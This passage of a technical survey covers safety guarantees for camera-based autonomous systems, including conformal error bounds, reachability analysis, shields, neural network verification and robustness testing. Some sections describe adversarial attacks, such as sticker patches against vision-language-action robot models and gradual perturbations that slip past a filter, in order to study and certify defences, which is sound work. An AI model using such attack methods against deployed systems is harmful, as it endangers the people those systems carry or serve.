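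error ≤ (R + SD)/(1 − Sφ)

provided that Sφ is below 1. (The theorem as printed leaves out the S in front of D, but the proof leads to the formula given here.) The deviation must also stay within the radius r around the training data in which S is valid. This is guaranteed if φ is at most (1 − D/r)/(S + R/r).

Suppose a car follows a recorded braking manoeuvre, with R = 1 m, S = 0.2, D = 1 m and φ = 2. The error is then at most 1.2/0.6 = 2 m and the deviation at most 5 m, so S has to be valid up to 5 m from the recorded states. If perception deteriorates faster, with S = 0.5, then Sφ = 1 and there is no bound, because a small error moves the car away from the data, which increases the error and moves the car further away.

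The designer can respond by choosing a less sensitive controller, but it will follow the planned path less closely. Dean and colleagues show that the condition is necessary for some systems. If the controller violates it, there is an error function with the permitted slope S that makes the system unstable.

The derivation is exact, but S must be estimated from data. Dean and colleagues sample many states around each training point, take the steepest observed increase in the error and add a correction. The correction depends on another smoothness constant, which they have to assume. They tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA with a convolutional network and with a method that matches each camera image to stored reference images. In 200 runs per setting, the robust controllers kept the vehicle near the training data, while standard controllers drove it away until perception failed.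 Dean and colleagues acknowledge that image matching may violate the smoothness assumption when it fails to find the right features, although the system behaved safely in their tests.

### Different bounds for different places

If perception errors depend on the state, a single bound for all states has to be as large as the largest error, as with the network that overestimates by 5%. The problem is worse in systems that use perception at every step, because the uncertainty accumulates.

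Reachability analysis shows how much the effects of perception errors can accumulate. Starting from a set of initial states, a program computes, for each time step, a set containing every state the system could be in, given the error bound. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for as long as the bound holds. This method can establish safety even when no short proof exists. Because the sets must include every possible case, a loose error bound makes them larger at every step, and each set is computed from the one before it.

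In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured this on the simulated car that has to climb a hill. They blurred the camera images, which made perception much worse in some positions than in others. With one error bound for all positions, the largest reachable set over 90 steps was 0.939 wide, about half the length of the track. When they divided the track into seven regions with separate bounds, the largest width fell to 0.115.

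Each region's bound is calculated by applying split conformal prediction to the largest error that each simulated run made in that region. The risks of the regions have to add up to the total accepted risk of 5%, so with seven regions each gets about 0.7%. By the union bound, all seven bounds then hold throughout a new run with probability at least 95%. Using more regions allows tighter bounds where perception is good, but it also gives each region a smaller share of the risk, which raises its bound.

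The placement of the region boundaries also matters. The largest reachable set was 0.230 wide with four equal regions and 0.520 wide with five. Waite and colleagues therefore choose the boundaries with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best candidates. The algorithm favours tight bounds in regions that the car visits often and early in the run, because early uncertainty has more time to grow. They used 500 runs to choose the boundaries and a separate 1,500 to calculate the bounds, which keeps the calibration runs exchangeable with new ones.

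The controller has only the car's estimated position, which may place the car in the wrong region. The reachability program can still apply the right bound because it works with sets of true states. If a set spans two regions, the program has to follow both possibilities separately, and the number of branches can grow quickly.

The bound can also vary with time instead of position. In the original comparison, this gave a largest set of 0.225. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, a follow-up by largely the same group, tuned the time-based method better and got 0.177. The position-based bound with seven regions still gave a smaller set, 0.115, or about a third less, but verification took 256 hours instead of 48.

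The follow-up also tested a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner with lidar. The best division helped only slightly, reducing the total area of the reachable sets from 2.469 to 2.456 m² and increasing the verified distance from the wall from about 20 to 21 cm. Separate bounds evidently help most where perception is much worse in some places than in others, and the blurred images on the hill were an extreme case. The hill climber was also easier than a real car in one respect, because the original study gave its controller the true velocity.

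In both studies, the reachability step is exact for the assumed equations of motion, and the 5% risk comes entirely from the error bounds. Changing the controller requires new calibration runs and a new verification.

### Shields

Some perception systems output a category instead of a number, and a set of possible categories has no margin to subtract. A shield is a filter that blocks actions it classifies as too dangerous in the current state. It can use such a set directly by permitting an action only if the action is acceptable in every state consistent with the set.

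If the braking car's estimate is 44 m, the true distance is between 41 m and 47 m. Driving on for another frame is acceptable only above 41 m, and the true distance could be exactly 41 m, so the shield makes the car brake. If the estimate is above 44 m, every possible distance is above 41 m, so the shield lets the car drive on. The shield therefore applies the same rule as the proof, which is to brake when the estimate is 44 m or less.

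A shield can also block every action. Suppose perception leaves two states possible, one with a stopped car just ahead and one with a clear road and a lorry close behind. The stopped car rules out driving on and the lorry rules out braking hard, so no action remains. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) calls this a stuck state. A real system would need a fallback, such as handing control to a human.

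Scarbro and colleagues studied a system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway, with a simulated wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. They divided the robot's position into five classes and its heading into three, giving 15 states, and allowed three actions (left, right and straight on). A network classified camera images, and conformal prediction turned its output into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. They used 825 of their 5,500 images for calibration.

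The shield permits an action in a given state if the risk of failure within the next few steps is at most λ, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. The study tested coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5%, values of λ from 10% to 30%, and runs of up to 30 steps. The baseline was a shield that used only the network's single best guess.

Higher coverage made failures rarer, but the robot got stuck more often because higher coverage requires larger sets of possible states, which leave fewer permitted actions. With 95% coverage, the robot completed its run more often than with the comparison shield, but with 99% or 99.5% it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs. A low failure rate is therefore not enough to judge a shield, since a robot that stops immediately stays on the taxiway but doesn't complete its run.

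These results come from a model checker, a program that calculates the probabilities of outcomes in a mathematical model. The model represents the camera and network by how often each set of states came up in the test images. The calculation is exact for the model, but the model assumes that errors in successive images are independent given the true state, which would not hold if the lens were dirty.

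The paper's theoretical results are weaker than its abstract suggests. Its global safety theorem states that a shielded system reaches an unsafe state within n steps with probability at most 1 − (1−λ)ⁿ. Scarbro and colleagues prove this only for perfect perception, a safe start and no stuck states, so it does not apply to the taxiing robot. The bound is also loose. With λ = 10% and 30 steps, it allows a failure probability of up to 96%, and guaranteeing at most 5% would require a λ of about 0.17%.

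The local safety property requires that, with probability at least 1−α, a single chosen action leaves some way to continue with a risk of at most λ, assuming perfect perception from then on. The abstract presents this as a result of the method, but the body describes it as a goal and leaves the proof to future work. The difficulty is again closed-loop distribution shift. The calibration images come from randomly chosen positions, but a shielded robot visits some positions much more often than others.

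### From frames to streets

In all these methods, the probability enters through the error bound. If the car stops whenever the bound holds, it stops with at least the probability that the bound holds. It is essential, however, that this probability refers to all the frames that the proof uses. Suppose a controller uses all 200 frames of an approach, and the team has a bound with 99% coverage:

| What the 99% refers to | What follows for the car |
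|---|---|
| A single frame | If failures are independent, the bound holds throughout an approach with probability 13%. Without independence, nothing follows. |
| A whole approach | The car stops in at least 99% of approaches. |
| All possible approaches in one environment | In at least 99% of environments, the car stops on every approach. |

A per-step error bound can give a very weak guarantee over a full run, as results from Yang and colleagues show. They simulate a small car that drives through a corridor using lidar, with a perception error bound that has 75% coverage (α = 0.25). They prove that the car stays safe for one control interval with probability at least 1−α and for m intervals with probability at least (1−α)^m. With their settings (Δ = 0.35 and an error bound of 0.34), an interval lasts about 7 ms, so a 30-second run has over 4,000 intervals. The guaranteed probability of staying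 safe for the whole run is therefore below 0.75^4,000, which is practically zero.

With the margin, 93 of 100 runs were safe, compared with 16 of 100 without it. The 93% is an empirical result and does not follow from the theorem. An error that exceeds the bound for 7 ms rarely causes a collision, but in the theorem every such error counts as a possible crash. To guarantee 95% for the whole run with the same intervals, α would have to be about 0.0012%. Yang and colleagues calibrate separately at each point of a grid of positions, so this would take more than 80,000 measurements at every grid point. They used 12,500 calibration measurements in total.

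A bound per approach avoids this problem, but it does not show how the failures are distributed. If the car fails in 1% of approaches, the failures might be spread evenly across all streets and days, or they might all happen on one street in a hundred, where the low sun shines straight into the camera. Someone who drives down that street every morning would then experience a failure every day.

*Perceive With Confidence* calibrates on whole rooms, so its bound applies per environment. If the bound holds in a room, the robot can cross that room any number of times without adding any risk from perception, as long as the room stays unchanged. If someone moves the chairs, the room counts as a new environment, with a new chance of failure.

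## Can a guarantee made before deployment be exact?

The guarantees so far are probabilistic because their bounds on perception errors come from recorded data. Exact verification tries to derive the bound from the network itself. A trained network is a fixed formula with known weights, so a program can compute limits on its output for a whole set of inputs without sampling them. For the braking car, it would be enough to prove that the estimate is at most 44 m whenever the true distance is between 40 m and 41 m. The three-line proof would then hold for every image in the set that the program checked.

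### Bounding a network's output

A ReLU unit, a common building block of such networks, adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative sum with zero. For example, a unit might compute u = max(0, a − b), where a and b are the brightness values of two pixels, with a between 0.2 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Interval arithmetic calculates with these ranges instead of single numbers. The difference a − b is at least 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so u lies between 0 and 0.5 for every permitted pair of brightness values.

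These bounds are exact for a single unit, but they become too wide when several units share inputs. Let a second unit compute v = max(0, a + b), which lies between 0.3 and 0.9, and let the next layer compute u − v. Interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.9 to 0.2, while the true range is −0.6 to −0.2. The lower bound of −0.9 cannot be reached because it needs both u = 0, which requires a dark first pixel, and v = 0.9, which requires a bright one.

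If safety requires u − v to be at most zero, this calculation leaves open whether the network is safe. Splitting the range of a at 0.4 and repeating the calculation for each part gives ranges of −0.7 to 0 and −0.8 to 0 for u − v, which proves that it is. Verification programs combine such splitting with tighter bounds than plain intervals give. Bounds that are too wide can leave a safe network unproven, though they never make an unsafe one look safe. The number of pieces can also grow very quickly.

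Reachability analysis then carries the bounds through the control loop. For the hill-climbing car, it uses computed bounds instead of conformal ones. The program divides the possible states into small cells, computes the range of commands in each cell, and uses the equations of motion to find which cells can come next. Errors again accumulate if the program treats related quantities as independent. For example, it may combine the shortest distance in a cell with the gentlest braking, although the network brakes that gently only at the longest distance.

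### The missing set of images

All this requires a set of inputs to start from. If a controller receives distance and speed as numbers, the engineer states their ranges. Cai, Fan and Bak point out in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) that there is no known way to describe mathematically which images a camera could produce in a given state. For example, the possible images of a car 5 m ahead depend on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road.

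One could consider all the images made by slightly changing the pixels of a recorded image. Programs can handle this set, and researchers have used it to find noise that steers a taxiing aircraft off the runway. But the set contains no new shadows or skid marks, so researchers have looked for a substitute for the camera that, unlike the camera, has a formula.

### A generator in place of the camera

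Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) did this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* for a small aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels, and a simple formula converts the estimates into a steering angle. To replace the camera, they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images like those in a training set. The GAN's inputs are the position, the heading and two extra numbers that account for other differences between images, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible.

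The generator and the aircraft's network together form a single network that takes four inputs, each with a known range, instead of 128 pixels. Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and checked two properties. The aircraft never leaves the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error. If the initial heading error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for starts near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, from which it probably does leave the runway.

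Both results hold for every image the generator can produce. The training images came from a flight simulator and show 200 m of one runway. Katz and colleagues note that the generator is unlikely to reproduce even these images exactly, so, strictly speaking, the proof may not cover any image from the simulator.

They therefore measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one. With the generator they used, the worst-matched training image differed from its nearest generated image by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. A generator trained in another way produced only images of the spaces between the centre line's dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered images that show a dash. The measurement reveals omissions this large, but a small distance does little to show that the proof holds for the real images, because neural networks can react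 strongly to small changes in an image.

Katz and colleagues also chose the range of the two extra numbers. They narrowed it after their first verification results revealed unrealistic images at the ends of the range. This seems reasonable, but it means they adjusted the set in the theorem after seeing those results.

Cai and colleagues later tightened the analysis by treating the generator, the controller and the equations of motion over several time steps as one network. For the taxiing aircraft, the earlier method's final reachable set was 175% larger than theirs. Tighter analysis allows proofs for more starting states, but it doesn't make the generated images more realistic.

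### A camera made of geometry

If the scene is simple enough, geometry can provide the formula. In an ideal pinhole camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide appears 45 pixels wide at 40 m and about 42 at 43 m. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) uses this kind of geometry for an aircraft approaching a runway. It models the runway as two lines, and a pixel in the 16 × 16 black-and-white image is 1 if a line passes through it.

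They wrote this rule as a ReLU network with hand-set weights and joined it to the neural controller. A ReLU network cannot exactly represent the division by distance that makes far objects look small, so they described the aircraft's position by where the ends of the runway lines appear in the image, which removes the division.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry set out to prove that the aircraft stays out of one unsafe region during the approach, over 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. They report that the controller satisfied this property and that the computation took an average of 76 seconds for each region of the state space. Their timing charts cover 100 random regions and the first 500 of 4,096. At this rate, checking all 4,096 would take about 86 hours.

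The hand-built network reproduces the pinhole camera model's image exactly, so the proof holds for that model. It may not hold for a real camera, because the model gives each aircraft position only one possible image, which shows nothing but the two lines and includes no noise or weather. Santa Cruz and Shoukry leave noise and uncertainty about the camera to future work.

### Counting mistakes instead of modelling images

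A proof can also leave out images altogether. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that follows the centre line of a taxiway, the same task as Scarbro and colleagues' shielded robot. The system's network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and processes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. In the proof, a table of probabilities replaces both the camera and the network, as in the shielding study.

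The table comes from 11,108 labelled images. For each true class of position or heading, it gives the share of images that TaxiNet assigned to each possible class. When the aircraft pointed straight ahead, for example, TaxiNet classified 67.5% of images correctly and 30.4% as a turn to one particular side. A model checker then calculated the probability that the aircraft eventually strays more than 8 m from the centre line or turns by more than 35 degrees.

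The published probabilities are enough to work out the first two steps by hand. An aircraft that starts straight on the centre line makes an unnecessary right turn with probability 26.6%. From its new state, perception errors cause a second right turn with probability 3.7%, and the model counts that second turn as exceeding 35 degrees. The aircraft therefore fails in this way within two steps with probability about 1%. This may overstate the risk for a real aircraft, since the model has only three heading classes and treats any second turn to the same side as a failure.

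The model can also underestimate the risk of a mistake. TaxiNet never placed the aircraft on the right in the 398 images taken from the far left of the taxiway, so the table gives this mistake a probability of zero. With a sample of that size, the true probability could still be as high as 0.75% (at 95% confidence), and the mistake can make the controller steer further left, off the taxiway.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the failure probabilities, but ignored transitions that never occurred in the data. The calculation finished within their two-hour limit only for horizons of up to four steps. Without the intervals, a horizon of 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds.

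Adding a guard reduced the failure probabilities. The guard rejects an image when values inside the network match a pattern associated with large errors, and about 82% of the images passed. With or without the guard, the analysis assumes that the labelled images are independent draws from the distribution the aircraft will encounter in use. It also treats successive errors as independent, as the shielding study does.

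Proofs over sets of images don't need this last assumption because they cover every sequence of permitted images, including one in which the same misleading shadow appears in every frame.

### More faithful images, and more proofs

The extra inputs of a GAN have no physical meaning, so it is unclear whether a proof for all values between −0.8 and 0.8 covers dusk. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives these inputs a physical meaning. For a braking car in the simulator CARLA, its image model receives the distance, the speed and the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof over this range covers any sun height, to the extent that the model draws it correctly.

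They tested the model by comparing its images with simulated frames held out from training. On a scale of structural similarity where 1 means identical, their colour model scored 0.82 and the earlier GAN scored 0.49, although the GAN has about 130 times as many parameters. For greyscale images, the scores were 0.71 and 0.45.

The comparison somewhat favours the new model. Its training frames came from the same collection as the test frames, and it was given the true height of the sun, while the GAN's extra inputs stayed at their central values. For the taxiing aircraft, the earlier generator had the advantage because it was distilled from a GAN trained on the test frames. The new model still did better, but only by 0.90 to 0.85.

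Akinwande and colleagues then verified the braking benchmark of Cai and colleagues, which resembles the running example. A car starts up to 60 m from an obstacle at up to 30 m/s, and its controller receives 20 images a second. A grid divides the starting states into 10,000 cells:

| Image model | Verification method | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | Earlier method (2024) | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
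| Greyscale GAN | New procedure (2026) | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model | New procedure (2026) | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The first two rows use the same GAN, so the improvement between them comes entirely from the new procedure, which, among other things, works backwards from the crash to compute which states could lead to it. The more faithful image model matters in the third row. The corresponding colour GAN was too large to verify because the problem did not fit into the graphics processor's memory. Of the 1,825 undecided cells in the third row, 1,822 have not yet been analysed.

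Over a third of the cells were found unsafe, but few of them are unsafe because of the controller. Even at the benchmark's full braking of about 7.9 m/s², a car cannot stop in time from roughly 32% of the starting states.

To get the colour result, Akinwande and colleagues also had to replace the benchmark's original type of perception network with a smaller one that is easier to verify. The smaller network's average distance error was 0.38 m, compared with 0.17 m for a network of the original type and size. Requiring a proof may therefore make perception less accurate.

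Akinwande and colleagues use simulated frames and state that no formal guarantee connects their image model to the camera. They also don't claim that their bounds account for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, so even within the stated set, the proofs are exact only up to rounding.

### When the new environment doesn't fit

A team that takes a verified system to a new place may want to know how much of the guarantee still applies. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, answer this with an interval Markov decision process, a model in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities instead of a single value. The method has three steps:

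1. Estimate from data how often perception makes each kind of error, with a confidence interval for each frequency.
2. Calculate the probability of staying safe for the worst frequencies within these intervals. Call the result 1 − β.
3. Collect labelled runs in the new environment and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that its error frequencies also lie within the intervals.

The result is a nested guarantee that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β.

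Suppose the braking car's original data put the frequency of one serious error between 0.5% and 2%. In a new city, the team finds the error in 15 of 1,000 independent test images. If the team considered every frequency equally likely beforehand, there is about an 85% probability that the new frequency lies within the original interval. If it instead finds the error in 50 of 1,000 images taken in fog, that probability is practically zero. The old safety calculation is still correct for its intervals, but it is no longer useful for the car in fog.

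Wider intervals are more likely to cover a new environment, but they also worsen the worst case and so weaken the safety bound. Peper and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic waypoint-following task and on the car that has to climb a hill, and report that it reliably distinguished familiar environments from shifted ones. The method requires labelled data from the new environment. Without such data, 1 − γ reflects only the team's prior beliefs.

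### A certificate against stickers

The changes an attacker can make to an image can be easier to define than those caused by weather. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) protects robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The attacker may put a sticker with any pattern anywhere in view, provided that it fits into a square of a fixed number of pixels in the image. The set of permitted changes is therefore exactly defined, even though the set of original images is not.

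The defence uses a set of masks, each covering part of the image, arranged so that at least one completely hides any permitted sticker. It computes an action with one mask in place, then recomputes the action with each mask in turn added as a second. If all the results are close to the first action, the robot executes the first action. One of the second masks must have hidden the sticker, so its result is the same as it would have been without the attack, and the executed action is close to that result. With 64 masks, a single decision can take over 4,000 runs of the network, although the program drops a first mask as soon as one comparison fails.

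Lu and colleagues use split conformal prediction to set the check's tolerance. The probability from this step describes only how often runs without an attack pass the check, and the statement about stickers involves no probability. Lu and colleagues allowed up to half of the runs without an attack to fail so that the tolerance could be tighter.

However, an action can be close to the undisturbed one and still be wrong. If the braking car used the same defence and the stopped vehicle had a sticker on it, the certificate might guarantee that the distance estimate is within 2 m of the estimate from a masked image without the sticker. If masking adds an error of at most 1 m, the total error is at most 3 m and the braking proof applies. But if the masks hide the stopped vehicle and both estimates are 20 m too long, the car crashes even though the certificate is still valid.

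To guarantee task success, Lu and colleagues must therefore also assume that a run completes the task whenever each of its actions stays close to some sticker-free masked prediction. They prove that certified runs succeed under this assumption, but their evidence that masked predictions preserve the right behaviour is experimental.

In simulated manipulation tasks under sticker attacks, one of four models completed 94% of runs, all of them with a certificate. Another completed 83.5%, but only 61.75% with a certificate. In ten trials on a real robot arm, a sticker reduced successes from nine to four. The defence raised them to six, of which three were certified. If the check fails, the robot still acts, but without a certificate, so nobody knows before a run whether the guarantee will cover it.

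### From the stated set to the road

Suppose a program has proved that the braking car stops for every sequence of images in some set. The team records 299 new approaches and finds that all their image sequences belong to the set. The team can then claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 99% of future approaches from the same distribution will stay within the set and end without a collision. The proof is exact for the set, but the guarantee for the road is probabilistic and needs as many recorded approaches as the conformal margin did.

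With a learned image generator, the team cannot perform this check literally, because real images almost never exactly match generated ones. It can instead check whether the estimate from every real frame lies within the range that the program computed for the true state. That is enough for the proof, since the controller receives only the estimate. In terms of perception contracts, the generator supplies a candidate for the permitted outputs M(x), and the team must use the recordings to show that the real network conforms to it.

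The exact proof is still useful because it covers combinations that 299 approaches could easily miss, such as a low sun at the distance where the car has to brake. It can also reveal a dangerous combination before anyone drives the car. But it is exact only for the stated set, and only data from real roads can show how often the camera's images fall outside that set.

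## What do robustness tests show when there is no exact proof?

Many perception networks are too large for exact proofs, so engineers also test them. They run ordinary approaches on a track or in a simulator, or they search for images or weather conditions that make perception fail. For the braking car, they look for an estimate above 44 m when the true distance is between 40 m and 41 m.

A search that finds such an image proves that the network can fail, but a search that finds none doesn't rule out failure on the images it didn't try. Suppose a program alters the pixels of one frame within a permitted amount, and the largest overestimate it can produce is 2.1 m. The worst overestimate is then at least 2.1 m. If a verification program computes an upper bound of 4.5 m for the same set of images, the worst case lies between 2.1 m and 4.5 m. The braking proof requires an overestimate of at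 most 3 m, so these results don't show whether the requirement is met. A better attack that produces an overestimate above 3 m would settle the question, as would a tighter analysis that brings the bound below 3 m.

### An upper and a lower bound

Most of the research on this gap concerns image classifiers. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly whatever permitted change an attacker makes. Nobody can try every change, so researchers use attacks and certificates to bound this share. An attack gives an upper bound, because a better attack might make the network misclassify more images. Certificates prove that particular images are robust, and they give a lower bound because some images without a proof may be robust too.

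In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured both bounds for the same network. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one test, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes could be at most 108/255, or about 0.42, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker who spreads this change evenly over all 3,072 values of an image can change each by about 2 of 255 brightness steps.

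The network classified 81.1% of the unaltered images correctly. Accuracy fell to 62.6% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and 40.4% of the images had a certificate. Robust accuracy on these test images is therefore between 40.4% and 62.6%. For 22.2% of the images, there is neither a successful attack nor a certificate. The gap is smaller for smaller changes. At 36/255, 69.9% of the images had a certificate and accuracy under AutoAttack was 76.1%.

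Lai and colleagues can certify an image without a search because they build the network so that its list of class scores never changes by more than the image does (a Lipschitz constant of at most 1). In the worst case, the correct class's score falls while the runner-up's rises, and the correct class's lead shrinks by √2 times the size of the image change. The largest permitted change is 0.42, so a lead of more than 0.42 × √2, or about 0.6, survives every permitted change. An image with a smaller lead gets no certificate, even if no permitted change would erase that lead.

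Some training methods nearly close the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, but the network may become much less accurate. Lai and colleagues list a network with a certified accuracy of 35.3% and an accuracy under attack of 35.4% when each colour value may change by up to 8/255. Almost no images are left undecided, but the network classifies only 48.9% of unaltered images correctly.

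### Defences that passed weak attacks

A network's accuracy under attack shows little about its robustness if the attack is weak. Early attacks altered an image in a single step. They calculated whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then changed all pixels at once by the permitted amount. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes the defenses and stronger attacks that followed. Adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data, made single-step attacks less successful. Attackers responded by taking many small steps and recalculating the direction after each one. Researchers then proposed defensive distillation, in which a network learns from another network's output probabilities, but later attacks defeated that too.

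A single-step attack can miss a harmful change to an image, because the direction it follows may be right only very close to the original image. A defence that passes such a test may have made the harmful images harder to find without removing them.

Researchers now usually run several different attacks and count an image as robust only if it survives all of them. AutoAttack does this with attacks that need no tuning, so a defender is less likely to choose weak settings by accident. Another safeguard is the adaptive attack, which *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes as one designed to get round a defence the attacker knows.

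Suppose the braking car ignores any estimate that differs by more than 2 m from what the previous frames suggest. This filter stops an attack that suddenly adds 4 m, but an attacker who knows about it can add 0.2 m per frame and make the estimate 4 m too long after 20 frames. Success against the sudden attack is therefore not evidence of robustness to the gradual one. Even a test with the best current attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, because a stronger attack may exist.

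### Searching for weather and shadows

Pixel attacks use changes that hardly anyone would notice. A search can also vary the time of day, the weather or the starting position, and the failures it finds are easier to imagine on a real runway. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VERIFAI*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) ran such a search on TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing system. They used VerifAI, a toolkit for falsification, which is an automated search for conditions in which a system violates its requirement.

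Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centre line. Fremont and colleagues wanted to include starts up to 8 m away from it, so for these tests they required the aircraft only to come within 1.5 m in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. They varied six quantities in the flight simulator X-Plane: the position along and across the runway, the heading, the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time of day.

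Initial random sampling was enough to find many failures. In over 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met the relaxed requirement only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the aircraft left the runway entirely.

VerifAI records how far each run was from violating the requirement, or how badly it violated it. By plotting this number against the conditions, Fremont and colleagues found three patterns:

- In the early morning, when the light is dim, TaxiNet consistently failed to follow the centre line.
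- Between about 1,350 m and 1,500 m along the runway, the aircraft veered off. Another runway crosses there and obscures the markings.
- On clear afternoons, performance went up and down irregularly, although the images were bright.

They suspected that the aircraft's own shadow caused the afternoon failures, since it appears in the image shortly after noon and is much fainter under clouds. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. They also repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so perception caused the failures rather than the steering controller. They could make this diagnosis because the simulator provides the ground truth.

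Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network on new images, with training sets of the same size as before:

| Training images | Met the relaxed requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original choice | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images near the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

With about 4,000 runs per network, chance accounts for only a percentage point or two, so the improvement in the simulator is real. Retraining on varied conditions also removed the dependence on clouds and time of day. At the crossing, even the last network typically strayed several metres from the centre line. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a simple prototype never intended for deployment.

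A third of the simulated runs had rain, and the aircraft could start up to 8 m from the line and up to 30 degrees off course. Real taxiing presumably has a very different mix of conditions, so the 86% is not an estimate of how often a real aircraft would succeed. The tests also used the same simulated runway as the training images, so they provide little evidence about other airports. Away from the crossing, the last network did worse than the other two retrained networks, so one of those might well be the better choice for a runway without a crossing.

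Repairing failures one at a time can also make a network perform worse. When Fremont and colleagues gave the network trained on random conditions further training with images of the crossing, its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. Further training with the same number of images from random conditions instead raised it from 82% to 85%. A team that retrains a network after a failure therefore has to repeat the old tests too.

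### How many passes are enough?

Random tests can bound the failure rate, even when no test fails. If a system fails in a share p of cases, the probability that n independent trials all succeed is (1−p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. After n trials without a failure, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most

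3/n

The 299 approaches needed for a 1% limit are an example of this rule. If all of the roughly 4,000 TaxiNet runs had succeeded, the limit would have been 0.075%, or one failure in about 1,300 runs.

A limit of one in a million takes about three million failure-free trials. At ten seconds per approach, the braking car would need almost a year of uninterrupted driving. If each approach on a test track takes five minutes to set up and run, the trials would take over 28 years. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the team would need about 4.7 million trials in total. If the team retrains the network to fix that failure, it has a new system and has to start counting again.

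The trials must also come from the conditions in which the car will operate, and they must be independent, so all the frames of one approach count as one trial. A simulator can run the approaches faster, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to simulated approaches.

### Why attacks don't count as random trials

A search for failures may be much better than random testing at finding them, but the 3/n rule doesn't apply to it. Suppose an attack alters one sunny image in a thousand small steps and never produces a dangerous estimate. Applying the rule with n = 1,000 would give a failure rate of at most 0.3%. But all thousand tests used nearly the same image, and the car might still fail on every foggy night.

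If the search does find failures, the share of runs that fail is equally misleading. Fremont and colleagues also used a sampler that gradually favours conditions that cause failures. After about 1,200 runs, it placed about 79% of starts between 1,400 m and 1,600 m, near the crossing, compared with 10% under uniform random sampling. If the aircraft failed from every start in this stretch and from nowhere else, uniform random tests would show 10% failures and the adapted sampler about 79%.

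In this case, weighting each failure by 10/79 corrects the figure. The correction requires that we know how likely the search was to choose each condition, and that every condition that can occur in operation had some chance of being chosen. A pixel attack usually meets neither requirement, because each step depends on the result of the previous one and most images have no chance of being chosen.

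Random tests have the opposite weakness. If the car fails only when a particular pattern is stuck to the vehicle ahead, three million ordinary approaches will almost certainly miss the failure, but someone who knows the pattern can cause it every time. A car with a failure rate of one in a million in ordinary traffic may therefore still fail whenever it is attacked, so a team that worries about both ordinary failures and attacks needs both kinds of test.

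### When a proof takes its constants from samples

Many of the control guarantees need a constant that bounds how fast some quantity can change, such as the slope S in Dean and colleagues' condition for staying near the training data. Estimating this constant from samples leaves the theorem correct but makes one of its premises an empirical result.

The estimate is also a lower bound, like the result of an attack, while the proof requires an upper bound. The steepest slope in a sample can be smaller than the steepest slope anywhere but, apart from measurement noise, never larger.

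Suppose the braking car's recordings show an overestimate of 2.8 m at both 40 m and 41 m, and the error never changes by more than 0.2 m per metre between neighbouring recordings. If that is the true maximum rate, the error between 40 m and 41 m is at most 2.9 m, so the car stops in time. But suppose glare adds 3 m to the error between 40.25 m and 40.75 m, where there is no recording. With frames at 41.5 m, 40.5 m and 39.5 m, the estimates are about 44.3 m, 46.3 m and 42.3 m. The car brakes at 39.5 m and hits the obstacle at 2.2 m/s (8 km/h). Every step of the proof was valid, but it assumed a maximum rate of 0.2 m per metre, which the glare exceeded.

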